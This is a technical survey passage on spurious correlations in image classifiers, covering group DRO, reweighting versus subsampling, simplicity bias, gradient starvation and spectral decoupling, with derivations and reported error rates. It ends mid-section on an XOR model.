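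Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, some choice of fixed weights has the group DRO solution among its minimizers. This can fail if the loss is not convex. In their example with two data points, group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to 1.0.

### Larger models do worse on the smallest groups

If weight decay helps because it prevents a perfect fit, a smaller model might help for the same reason. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues varied model size while training with reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set.

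A ResNet-10, a small image network, was trained on CelebA at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in the test set. As width grew, training error fell to zero and average test error improved, but worst-group test error rose to more than 60%. In the large models, the smallest groups had the highest test error: blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds.

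For Waterbirds they used a simpler model, a linear classifier fitted to random features. A fixed, pretrained network turned each picture into a list of features, and a random projection turned these into between 1 and 10,000 new ones. With reweighting, the lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, reached with 90 random features, too few to fit the training set. The best model that did fit it had an error of 42.4%. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size, so the harm from size is the loss of a benefit that reweighting gives small models.

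A simulation tested whether the spurious feature was responsible. Each of 3,000 examples had 100 noisy copies of the label as core features and 100 much less noisy copies of a spurious attribute, which agreed with the label in 90% of the examples. As in the real data, very large models had a higher worst-group error (about 55%) than the best small model (28.5%). Larger models did better in every group when the spurious features contained only noise. They also did better when the majority and minority groups were equal in size, or when the spurious features were noisier than the core features. Size was harmful only when the minority was small and the spurious features were more informative than the core features.

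### Counting the examples that a model has to memorize

A model with enough parameters can fit an example by memorizing it, that is, by using details that no other example shares. It can then reach zero training error in at least two ways. It can use the spurious feature and memorize the minority examples, or it can use the core feature and memorize the examples where noise makes that feature misleading.

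In the simulation, averaging the 100 core features gives the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, which has the wrong sign 16% of the time. The spurious attribute is almost always readable. With 3,000 examples, 300 of them in the minority groups, a model that uses the spurious attribute has to memorize those 300, while a model that uses the core features has to memorize about 476. A model that memorizes as few examples as possible will therefore use the spurious attribute. In this simple count, that happens whenever the minority's share of the data is smaller than the error rate of the core features.

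The preference for less memorization follows from the preference for small weights. In the model that Sagawa and colleagues analyze, an input consists of one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles and have nearly the same squared length, $s^2$. Weights that point along the noise vector of one example therefore change the output for that example and hardly any other. To add $c$ to its margin, these weights need a squared norm of $c^2/s^2$. Memorizing $k$ examples by the same amount takes

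$$\|w_{\text{noise}}\|^2 \approx \frac{k c^2}{s^2},$$

so the cost is proportional to the number of examples.

The spurious route puts a weight of 1 on an almost noiseless spurious feature. The majority examples then get a margin of about 1 and the minority examples about $-1$, so each minority example needs another 2 from its noise vector to reach a margin of 1. The total squared norm is about $1 + 4 n_{\min}/s^2$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples. On the core route, a constant fraction of all $n$ examples must rely on the noise features to reach the margin, so the squared norm is at least a constant times $n/s^2$. When $n_{\min}$ is a small enough fraction of $n$, the spurious route has the smaller norm, and the max-margin classifier uses the spurious feature. Minimizing the norm also produces geometric skew, but here each exception adds separately to the squared norm.

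Theorem 1 covers all classifiers that fit the data, including those that mix the two routes. Suppose that:

- at most one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority, and there are at least 100 minority examples;
- the core feature equals the label plus noise with a variance of at least 1;
- the noise in the spurious feature is very small, with a variance of at most $1/(16 \log 100 n_{\text{maj}})$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples;
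- $s^2$ is at most $n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$.

If there are enough noise features, then with high probability the max-margin classifier is wrong on at least two thirds of new examples in its worst group. Without noise features, the reweighted classifier's worst-group error is below one quarter when the minority share is 1 in 2,001, the core noise has variance 1, the spurious feature has no noise and data is unlimited.

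The first condition implies a training set of at least 200,100 examples. In Waterbirds the two minority groups make up 5% of the data, a hundred times the share the theorem allows. So the theorem proves that model size can cause this kind of harm but doesn't predict the error rates on the benchmarks. It also requires a noisy core feature, whereas the bird's body should determine the label in almost every Waterbirds picture. The linear theorem of Puli and colleagues partly addresses this second mismatch, because its core feature is perfect and the classifier still fits minority examples through their individual noise.

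### Why reweighting fails where subsampling works

Reweighting doesn't change which examples a model has to memorize. When the data can be fitted perfectly, the reweighted classifier with a vanishing weight penalty is the max-margin classifier, exactly as in ordinary training. The weights drop out because the loss is nearly exponential at large margins. Multiplying the loss of an example with margin $m$ by a weight $c$ gives

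$$c\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln c)},$$

which has the same effect as subtracting $\ln c$ from the margin. In CelebA, reweighting gives a blond man 52 times the weight of a non-blond woman, and $\ln 52$ is about 4. When margins are around 4, such a shift matters a great deal. When they are around 40, it is a tenth of the margin, and as they grow further it becomes negligible.

The same formula may explain why reweighting worked in the 2019 experiments with tuned weight decay and stopping times. Weight decay and early stopping both keep the margins small, so the shift still has an effect. The large CelebA networks of 2020 failed after an ordinary amount of training, so the problem can occur without margins growing indefinitely.

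Subsampling discards examples at random from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. In the simulated data this leaves 600 examples, 300 in the minority groups and 300 in the majority groups. A model that relies on the spurious feature must still memorize 300 examples, but one that relies on the core feature now has to memorize only about 95, because most of the examples with a misleading core feature are gone. The model with the smallest norm should therefore switch to the core feature.

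On CelebA, subsampling keeps 3.4% of the training set, with 1,387 examples in each of four groups. A large network trained on this subset had an average test error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%. The narrow network trained on all the data with reweighting had an average error of 11.3% and a worst-group error of 25.6%. After subsampling, increasing the model's size lowered both errors on CelebA, on Waterbirds and in the simulation. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that using a large model may conflict with using all the data, because both reduce the average error but only one at a time seemed to lower the worst-group error.

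### Why the larger group pulls the boundary

Throwing away 97% of a dataset can improve worst-group error, even though learning theory usually predicts that more data helps. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, after Idrissi and colleagues had found that elaborate methods had no clear advantage over subsampling. The max-margin boundary depends only on the examples closest to it, and a large group usually has more extreme examples than a small one.

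Suppose that the examples of every group scatter around its center with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The largest of 100 such noise values is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. Let the group centers be at $\pm 5$ on the core feature and $\pm 0.6$ on the spurious feature, with 10,000 examples in each majority group and 100 in each minority group. If the classifier uses only the core feature, the closest majority examples are about 1.15 from the boundary and the closest minority examples about 2.49. Putting some weight on the spurious feature increases the majority's distance from the boundary and reduces the minority's, which is larger to begin with. The smallest distance reaches its maximum of 1.19 when the weights are 0.99 on the core feature and 0.12 on the spurious feature.

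If each majority group also has only 100 examples, the closest examples of every group are about 2.49 away. Any weight on the spurious feature would bring some group closer, so the best weight is zero. Subsampling makes no such difference when the noise is uniformly distributed, because uniform noise has a fixed maximum and, with enough data, both the large and the small groups have members near it.

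Chaudhuri and colleagues prove both cases for data with imbalanced groups. If the extremes of the majority groups reach far enough beyond those of the minority groups, the max-margin classifier converges to the classifier that would be ideal if the minority didn't exist, and subsampling gives a lower worst-group error. If the difference between the extremes vanishes relative to the separation along the spurious feature, the max-margin classifier converges to a classifier that uses only the core feature. Nagarajan and colleagues had observed, but not proved, that larger samples need larger weights to fit, and this analysis also gives a concrete reason for that trend.

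The theory explains the direction of the effect better than its size. In the Gaussian example, either classifier would misclassify fewer than one new minority example in a million, while real networks misclassify a large share of their worst group. The argument requires separable training data, and in low dimensions separability already makes errors rare.

In their experiments, Chaudhuri and colleagues used the internal features of a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on each dataset. Refitting the final layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA, though average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95% to 91%. The worst-group gains were almost the same when they first compressed the features to four numbers per picture: accuracy rose from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. A linear classifier on four numbers cannot memorize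 thousands of individual pictures, so balanced data can help even without memorization in the final layer. However, the network that produced the four numbers may have memorized pictures earlier. Histograms of the features had long tails, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't show how much of the gain the tails explain.

### Regularization without group labels

Weight decay made group DRO work, but it made ordinary training worse on the minority groups of Waterbirds and CelebA. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyze a setting where the second effect appears without any minority group. They fit a linear model to a numerical label with the squared loss and an $\ell_2$ penalty of strength $\lambda$. The label depends only on the core features, but the spurious features correlate with the core features.

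The simplest version has one feature of each kind, both with variance 1, and a correlation of $\alpha$ between them. Let the label equal the core feature. With unlimited data, the solution is

$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{1 + \lambda - \alpha^2}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \alpha^2}, \qquad w_{\text{sp}} = \frac{\alpha\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \alpha^2}.$$

Without a penalty, the spurious weight is zero. A penalty makes it cheaper to spread the weight over two correlated features than to put it all on one. For $\alpha = 0.9$ the weights are:

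| $\lambda$ | $w_{\text{core}}$ | $w_{\text{sp}}$ | $w_{\text{sp}} / w_{\text{core}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

The spurious weight rises, then falls only because a strong penalty shrinks every weight. Bombari and Mondelli measure reliance on the spurious features by replacing an example's core features with unrelated ones and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This measure also rises and then falls. In a classifier, only the sign of the output matters, so the last column is more relevant, and it keeps rising.

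Some penalty lowers the test loss here when data are limited and noisy, though there would be no reason to use one with unlimited data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that if the core features are uncorrelated with each other and there are enough examples per feature, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in the range where reliance on the spurious features is positive and grows as the penalty increases. Tuning $\lambda$ on data like the training data therefore selects a model that uses the spurious features.

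They then ask what changes when the model is very large. Their large model applies a fixed random projection and a nonlinear function to the $D$ input features, producing $p$ new features, and fits a linear model to these. When $p$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, its predictions approach those of ordinary linear regression on the original inputs with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}\,\frac{D}{n} + \frac{D}{\mu_1^2\, p}\,\lambda.$$

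Here $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the nonlinear function and $\tilde\mu$ measures the rest. The first term remains even when $\lambda = 0$. The nonlinear part behaves like separate noise for each example, which has the same effect as a penalty. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, $\tilde\lambda$ was about 0.05 for the tanh function, and the model relied on the spurious features without any explicit penalty. For a nearly linear function, $\tilde\lambda$ was about 0.005 and the reliance almost disappeared.

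The first term doesn't contain $p$. Once the model is much larger than the dataset, making it larger has almost no effect, so this theory gives no reason to expect worst-group error to keep rising with size. This doesn't contradict the CelebA experiment, because that experiment used reweighting and a classification loss. A two-layer network trained on colored digits and on pictures of boats and trucks relied on the spurious features when the penalty was close to zero. The theory predicts this for large models but not for plain linear regression.

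### A handful of examples can be enough

In the memorization account, memorizing one example affects almost no others, because no two examples share the same noise. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested what happens when a few examples do share an unusual detail. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or a patch of random noise, to between 1 and several thousand training pictures of one class. The datasets were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, each with at least 50,000 training examples. They then added the pattern to test pictures and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1.

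With the strongest noise pattern, three examples were enough for a clear increase in all three datasets and for both reported classes. Small, localized patterns had a weaker effect. Accuracy on unmodified test pictures hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy on test pictures with the pattern began to drop more sharply at around 10 to 100 examples. In an experiment with natural contexts, such as autumn or water, the researchers removed all pictures with a given context from the training set, then put back ten of them, all from a single class. In five of nine trials, the network then assigned significantly more pictures with that context to that class.

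Here the pattern never appears with another label in the training data, so there are no exceptions to memorize and no minority group to reweight or balance. Weight decay and random noise added to the inputs reduced the effect without much loss of accuracy, but neither removed it. Yang and colleagues also found that networks with more parameters did not always learn these rare correlations more easily, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had found that they did learn common ones more easily. Larger models are therefore not always more vulnerable to spurious correlations, even among image classifiers.

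### Do the groups have to be equal?

Subsampling aims for groups of equal size, which the counting argument doesn't require. In the simulated data, the core route becomes easier as soon as the minority makes up more than 16% of the examples. Pan, Wang and colleagues studied the question for all possible proportions of four groups in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026). They began with a theoretical model in which both features are Gaussian and the classifier is the linear one that is most accurate on the training distribution. Equal groups gave an accuracy of 92.1%, averaged over the groups, and a tenth of the 117,649 combinations of proportions reached at least 91.8%.

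Pan and colleagues then trained networks on 343 combinations for each of four datasets. On a new version of Waterbirds, the best tenth of combinations scored between 95.9% and 96.6% with a ResNet-50, and equal groups scored 95.3%. Each combination was run only once, so luck will have raised some of the top scores. When the team repeated top combinations with three random seeds, the averages ranged from 95.4% to 96.5%, so many unequal combinations at least match the balanced one.

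The theory is useful for deciding which examples to collect next. Their method uses the group accuracies of one trained network to estimate how easy each feature is to read, then calculates which small change in the group proportions would raise accuracy fastest. They compared this with moving straight towards equal groups, from three starting points on each of the four datasets. After 15 steps, their method had higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons, for example 73.2% against 65.8% from one starting point on Waterbirds. However, they had picked starting points where the theory predicted a large difference, and these also had very unequal classes. The method has no advantage over balancing when the classes are equal in size and the spurious correlation is equally strong in both.

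The same starting point also shows the weakness of repeating examples. Its groups had 6,404, 1,444, 1,124 and 28 images. Repeating images until every group had 6,404 barely changed worst-group accuracy, which was 36.6% compared with 37.6% before. Resampling to the unequal proportions the method recommended gave 54.1%. Subsampling to equal groups kept 28 images from each group, 112 in total, and gave an accuracy of 77.7% averaged over the groups. Subsampling to the recommended proportions kept 454 images and gave 90.1%. Much of that gain may come from having four times as many images.

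### Reliable prediction sets are a different goal

Some applications need a statement of uncertainty more than a single best guess. A classifier can then return a prediction set, a list of labels chosen to include the true label at a stated rate, say 90%. Coverage is the share of examples whose set contains the true label. A label enters the set if its score passes a threshold, which is calibrated on held-out examples. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) asked whether group DRO and reweighting make these sets reliable for the worst group.

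They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM, group DRO or reweighting, then fitted an ordinary final layer to each network's features. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 51.6% after ERM, 73.8% after group DRO and 46.6% after reweighting. On CelebA it was 39.6%, 47.0% and 36.4%. Reweighting again did not help, but these results measure only each method's effect on the features, and the training setup was deliberately simple. Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds in the 2019 experiments, which tuned the regularization and trained the final layer with the same objective as the features.

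With one threshold for all groups, worst-group coverage on Waterbirds differed by 24.9 points between the three networks. With a separate threshold for each group, it differed by 0.4 points. This small difference is close to guaranteed, because each threshold is set so that about 90% of its own group passes, whatever the network has learned. The failure of a single threshold is more informative. With one threshold, an ordinary classifier built on features from the image-text model CLIP covered 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of its worst group. Separate thresholds raised worst-group coverage to 85%.

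The method needs the true or predicted background of each new picture. Octadion and colleagues found that predicted backgrounds usually worked nearly as well as true ones. The sets also grew. In the CLIP example, the average set for the worst group went from 1.08 to 1.28 labels. With only two possible labels, a set that contains both is always right but carries no information. The thresholds don't change the network or its scores, so a network that mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird still ranks the labels in the wrong order.

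## Why networks prefer simple features to equally predictive complex ones

The explanations so far depend on the scale of the features, the noise in them and the sizes of the groups, but not on how complex the features are, even though the color of a background seems much simpler than the shape of a bird. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict the label at least as well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how strong this tendency can be by building datasets in which a simple and a complex feature both predict the label.

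### Two pictures in one

Each image in their best-known dataset shows a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class combines a 0 with an automobile, and the other combines a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to classify the image. After training, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the corresponding half of a randomly chosen image, so that only the other half still predicted the label. They measured performance by AUC, which is 1 if the network's outputs rank every example of one class above every example of the other, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random.

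Replacing the digits lowered the AUC from 1.00 to between 0.50 and 0.54, across four network architectures and three choices of classes. Replacing the photographs left it at 1.00 and hardly changed the logits. The outputs therefore ignored the photographs, even though a network trained on the photographs alone told automobiles from trucks with 95.4% accuracy. (Refitting only the last layer can recover the complex feature from networks trained on such images, so the earlier layers may still represent it.)

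An accuracy of 95.4% is slightly lower than what the digits allow, so the features being compared are not quite equally predictive. Shah and colleagues also used synthetic data in which every feature predicts the label perfectly. They define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy with that feature alone. A coordinate that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a coordinate on which the two classes alternate in five bands needs four.

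With one simple coordinate and 49 banded ones, the networks used only the simple one, and they did the same with 249 banded coordinates. When the simple coordinate was missing, the same networks learned the banded ones from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy. A boundary that used all the coordinates would be much further from the data points, so a preference for wide margins in the input space cannot explain this result. Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer.

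The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less predictive. In another dataset, the simple coordinate allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the banded ones (now with seven bands) allowed 100%. Shah and colleagues tried 180 hyperparameter combinations for each of six network sizes. The best networks scored 94.0–94.9% on test data but 98.4–99.9% on training data. They must have memorized most of the training examples that the simple coordinate misclassified, without learning to use the banded coordinates, which would have classified them correctly.

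Switching from SGD to Adam or RMSProp made no difference, and neither did dropout, weight decay or changing the scale of the initial weights. Combining several networks did not help because they all made the same mistakes. Starting training from a network that already relied on the banded coordinates did help, and the network kept some of that reliance.

Something similar happens with real images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks where the label depends on fine texture, such as classifying tissue samples and fabrics. Networks relied mostly on low-frequency components, the gradual changes in brightness across an image. Removing these components from the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%, so the networks had been neglecting more predictive detail. The gain was as much as 40% on foggy images, but fog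 consists largely of low frequencies, so the removal also filtered out some of the fog.

### Gradient starvation

A network that classifies the stacked images by the digit has little left to learn from the photographs. With the logistic loss, each training example changes the weights in proportion to

$$\sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}},$$

where $m$ is the margin of the example. The factor is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is around 0. Once the digit has raised the margin to 4, the factor is about 0.018. It multiplies the whole gradient of the example, including the part that would teach the network about the photograph, so that part is now 28 times weaker as well.

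The effect appears in a linear model with two features, an easy one equal to $3y$ and a hard one equal to $y$, where $y$ is the label. Both weights start at zero. Every gradient step changes the weights in the ratio 3 to 1, so the features contribute to the margin in the ratio 9 to 1. When the margin reaches 4, the hard feature has contributed 0.4. If the model had trained on the hard feature alone for the same time, the margin would have reached 1.6.

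The term "gradient starvation" comes from Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, who used it for frequent features that slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended it to strong and weak features and proved a result for very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training. The output of such a network is approximately a linear function of the weights. Measured from their starting values, the margins of all training examples are

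$$m = Y\Phi_0\theta, \qquad Y\Phi_0 = U S V^T.$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of weights, $Y$ is a diagonal matrix of labels, and each row of $\Phi_0$ is the gradient of the output for one example at the start of training. The second equation is the singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into perpendicular directions. Pezeshki and colleagues call each direction in $V$ a feature. Its strength $s_j$, the matching diagonal entry of $S$, measures how much the outputs change when the weights move in that direction. The network's response to the feature is $z_j = \sum_i U_{ij} m_i$, a weighted sum of the margins.

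They train with weight decay of strength $\lambda$. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives the final weights

$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i \sigma(-m_i)\, y_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the row of $\Phi_0$ for example $i$. An example with a large margin contributes little to the final weights, whichever feature produced that margin. Theorem 2 covers two features with a small overlap between them, where $s_1 > s_2$. It states that

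$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

so making the stronger feature stronger lowers the final response to the weaker one.

The proof uses an approximation that holds when $\lambda$ is small compared with the squared strengths. It applies to the end of training, while the argument about shrinking gradients concerns what happens during training. A "feature" in this theorem need not be anything a person would name. For example, when birds and backgrounds usually match, the strongest direction is generally a mixture of the two.

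### Spectral decoupling

The same equations suggest a remedy. Under weight decay, the cheapest weights that produce the responses $z_j$ have a squared norm of $\sum_j z_j^2 / s_j^2$, so a response to a strong feature costs less than an equal response to a weak one. Pezeshki and colleagues replace weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits, which they call spectral decoupling:

$$\sum_i \left[\log\left(1 + e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2} f(x_i)^2\right].$$

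Since $\sum_i f(x_i)^2 = \sum_j z_j^2$, the penalty now weights every response equally. The loss also splits into separate terms, one for each example. If the model is large enough to set every margin independently, all margins reach the same value $m$, which satisfies $\sigma(-m) = \lambda m$. This solution no longer depends on the strengths, although gradient descent still learns strong features faster during training.

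Consider again the four cow and camel points, now with a background of $+2$ or $-2$ and 95% of the examples in the majority group. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ added to the average loss, the solutions are:

| Penalty | $w_{\text{core}}$ | $w_{\text{sp}}$ | Majority margin | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1.01 | 0.76 | 2.54 | −0.52 |
| Spectral decoupling | 1.63 | 0 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

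Weight decay leaves every minority example misclassified, though a much weaker penalty would avoid this. Spectral decoupling entirely removes the model's reliance on the background, but this works only because some examples have the wrong background. If the two features always agreed, any loss that depends only on a linear model's output would leave their weights in the same ratio as before. The linear theory therefore gives no reason to expect spectral decoupling to make a network use the photographs in the stacked images.

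Pezeshki and colleagues trained a nonlinear two-layer network on two crescent-shaped classes, placed so that a straight line could just separate them. The network relied on horizontal position alone and did not learn the curve between the classes. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not change this, but spectral decoupling produced a curved boundary with a wider margin.

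### What the penalty achieved

On CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% with ERM to 83.2%, averaged over ten runs, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO, which requires group labels for training, reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.8%. Learning from failure, which trains two networks at once, reached 81.2%.

For this experiment they used a modified penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}(f(x) - \gamma)^2$, with a separate $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ for each class. They chose the four values that gave the best worst-group performance. Blond hair is much rarer than non-blond hair in CelebA, so some of the gain may come from treating the two classes differently.

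The squared-logit loss that Puli and colleagues tested on Waterbirds and CelebA is also spectral decoupling, again with penalties that depend on the class. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for ERM too. The table adds a third dataset, CivilComments, which consists of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not. Its spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs. For the last two columns, Puli and colleagues selected models by validation accuracy averaged over the classes, which requires no group labels.

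| Dataset | ERM, tuned with group labels | Spectral decoupling, tuned with group labels | ERM, tuned without | Spectral decoupling, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8 | 81.4 | 57.5 | 70.3 |
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 80.5 | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| CivilComments | 60.1 | 69.9 | 60.7 | 67.8 |

The penalty helped in every comparison, but its gain on CelebA shrank from 43 points to 9 when the baseline was tuned ERM. The two ERM runs behind the 72.8% had a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

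Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the spectral decoupling penalty on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. The color matches the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ERM and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on gray images. They tuned the hyperparameters on the test distribution, which was usual for this dataset, but they note that this is unrealistic.

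The network trained with the penalty still used color. On images with the digits removed and only the misleading color left, it was right 9.4% of the time, the same as the ERM network. But it was much less confident on these images, so shape could outweigh color when both were present. Shape is also noisier than color in this dataset, which could explain ERM's use of color without starvation. The success of the penalty here is therefore weak evidence for the theory that led to it.

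### Starvation or unequal margins?

Puli and colleagues argue that spectral decoupling works for a different reason. The approximation behind Theorem 2 assumes that each feature belongs almost entirely to a single example. In their linear task, hundreds of examples share the same background, which violates this assumption, yet spectral decoupling still works.

Puli and colleagues credit the push towards equal margins instead, and the cow and camel example fits this explanation. They also designed three other losses that discourage large margins in different ways, and each beat ERM on all three datasets in the table. Discouraging large margins is therefore probably more important than the specific derivation of spectral decoupling.

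This undermines the theorem more than it undermines the simple argument about shrinking gradients. The network still learns little about the core feature from majority examples whose margins are already large, and the earlier analysis of statistical skew depends on the same fact. Equal margins explain why the remedy works when there are exceptions to learn from, but not the result on the stacked images, where a network that uses only the digit can give every example the same margin.

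### When more data removes a shortcut, and when it adds one

Shah and colleagues found that a network can keep using a simple feature that predicts less well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a rule for when it should switch. They treat learning as compression: the best model is the one that allows the shortest description of the training labels, including the description of the model itself. For a model $p$ and $N$ examples, the expected length in bits is

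$$L(p) + N h(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the cost of describing the model and $h(p)$ is the average number of bits needed to correct its predictions for one example. A complex model with a higher $L$ and a lower $h$ becomes the better choice when

$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{h_{\text{simple}} - h_{\text{complex}}}.$$

In the first of two cases Marty and colleagues tested with digits, the color matches the label 75% of the time and the digit always does. Encoding the label takes 0.81 bits per example using color, and almost none using the digit once the network has learned it. If the digit took 2,000 more bits to describe than the color, the network would switch to the digit at about 2,500 examples, so more data would remove the shortcut.

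In the second case, 15% of the labels contradict the digit, so knowing the digit leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty per example. The color is useless by itself because its meaning is reversed in half of the images, but a column of pixels at the edge of each image contains one of 100 patterns that show whether it is reversed. A network that memorizes these patterns can use the color to predict every label, but it will fail on images with new patterns. The digit is the better choice only when there is little data, so limiting the amount of data protects against learning the spurious feature.

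The description length of a neural network is hard to calculate, so the researchers estimated it from learning curves. They trained networks on one feature at a time with more and more examples, and added up the extra loss on new examples until the network had learned the feature. By this measure, a simple feature is one that a network learns from few examples. They then varied how complex and how predictive the features were, compared the predicted switching points with those of networks trained on all the features together, and found a correlation of 0.976.

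This is a strong result, but only for small networks with two hidden layers and candidate models that each use a separate set of features. Real networks changed gradually and used both features near the switching point. The theory also takes each feature's learning curve as given, so it predicts which feature a network will use but does not explain why gradient descent learns one of them from fewer examples.

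The noisy dataset of Shah and colleagues would be a harder test. Its simple coordinate leaves the label undetermined in 10% of the examples, so encoding the labels with it takes an extra 0.1 bits per example on average, or 4,000 bits for the 40,000 training examples. The networks did not switch to the banded feature, although they should have if it takes fewer than 4,000 additional bits to describe.

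### Does the optimizer matter?

If strong features keep a network from learning weak ones, an optimizer that learns all features at the same rate should reduce the problem. Muon, which some developers of large language models use for its speed, comes close to doing so. Ordinary gradient descent changes a weight matrix in proportion to the gradient matrix $G$, which has the singular value decomposition $USV^T$. Muon uses approximately $UV^T$ instead (with momentum included in $G$), so directions with small singular values get steps about as large as those with large ones.

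In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared Muon with gradient descent. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns the directions one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at once. They then trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits with one added pixel, whose position indicated the class, and tested it on digits without the pixel.

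Which optimizer did better depended on the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the stronger feature, so SGD learned it first and reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon, which learned both features together. When the pixel was bright, SGD mainly learned the pixel and Muon did better. Muon therefore protects against a spurious feature that is stronger than the core feature, but increases reliance on a weaker one. Peak accuracy also overstates what training would achieve in practice, because choosing when to stop requires images without the pixel.

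In two further experiments, the order of learning affected whether a network found a rule that several tasks shared. In one, a small transformer learned to count cyclically from 1 to 8 in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. It could then also count in steps of −2 if trained with SGD, but not if trained with Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues did not test large models, so it is unclear whether either effect matters for language models.

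### Disagreements about what is simple

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) criticized earlier work for lacking a general, rigorous definition of a feature, and proposed one for networks with a single hidden layer. Definitions of simplicity also differ, and sometimes give opposite answers about which feature is simpler.

The clearest case is the single pixel, because a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly using it. Handwritten digits need a more complicated boundary, so the pixel is simpler if simplicity means a boundary with few straight pieces. Yet SGD relied more on the digit when the pixel was faint. Neither the number of pieces nor the pixel's spread over all frequencies changes with brightness, so neither explains the switch. Feature strength does predict it, since a fainter pixel is a weaker feature.

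In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, the background and the core feature are equally simple when measured by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, since each needs only one. The classifier relied on the background because of its larger scale. For the stacked images, Shah and colleagues did not count pieces but assumed that digits are simpler than photographs. This is plausible, but the digits also have stronger contrast and vary less within a class, and the experiment does not show which of these differences made the networks rely on the digits.

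Counting pieces has the advantage of depending only on the data. Strength depends on the network and its initial weights, and description length depends on the whole training procedure, so by either measure the same feature can be simple for one network and complex for another. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining could give a complex feature a short description length, because a pretrained network may need only a few examples to learn to use it.

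## A two-layer network that learns the shortcut before the signal

A single input is simpler than the product of two inputs by almost any definition of simplicity. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) use a single input as the shortcut and a product of two inputs as the signal. They analyze how a small nonlinear network trains from random starting weights, and what error rates result. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first. If the minority group is small enough, the network still has not learned the product after about the time it would need to learn the product alone.

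### A label that no single core input predicts

Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y = -x_1 x_2$, the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two inputs, which is $+1$ when they differ and $-1$ when they agree. The spurious feature is $x_3$, which equals the label with probability $1 - \lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the minority group's share of the data. The other $d - 3$ inputs are random noise.

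Early gradient steps mostly follow the correlation between the label and each single input:

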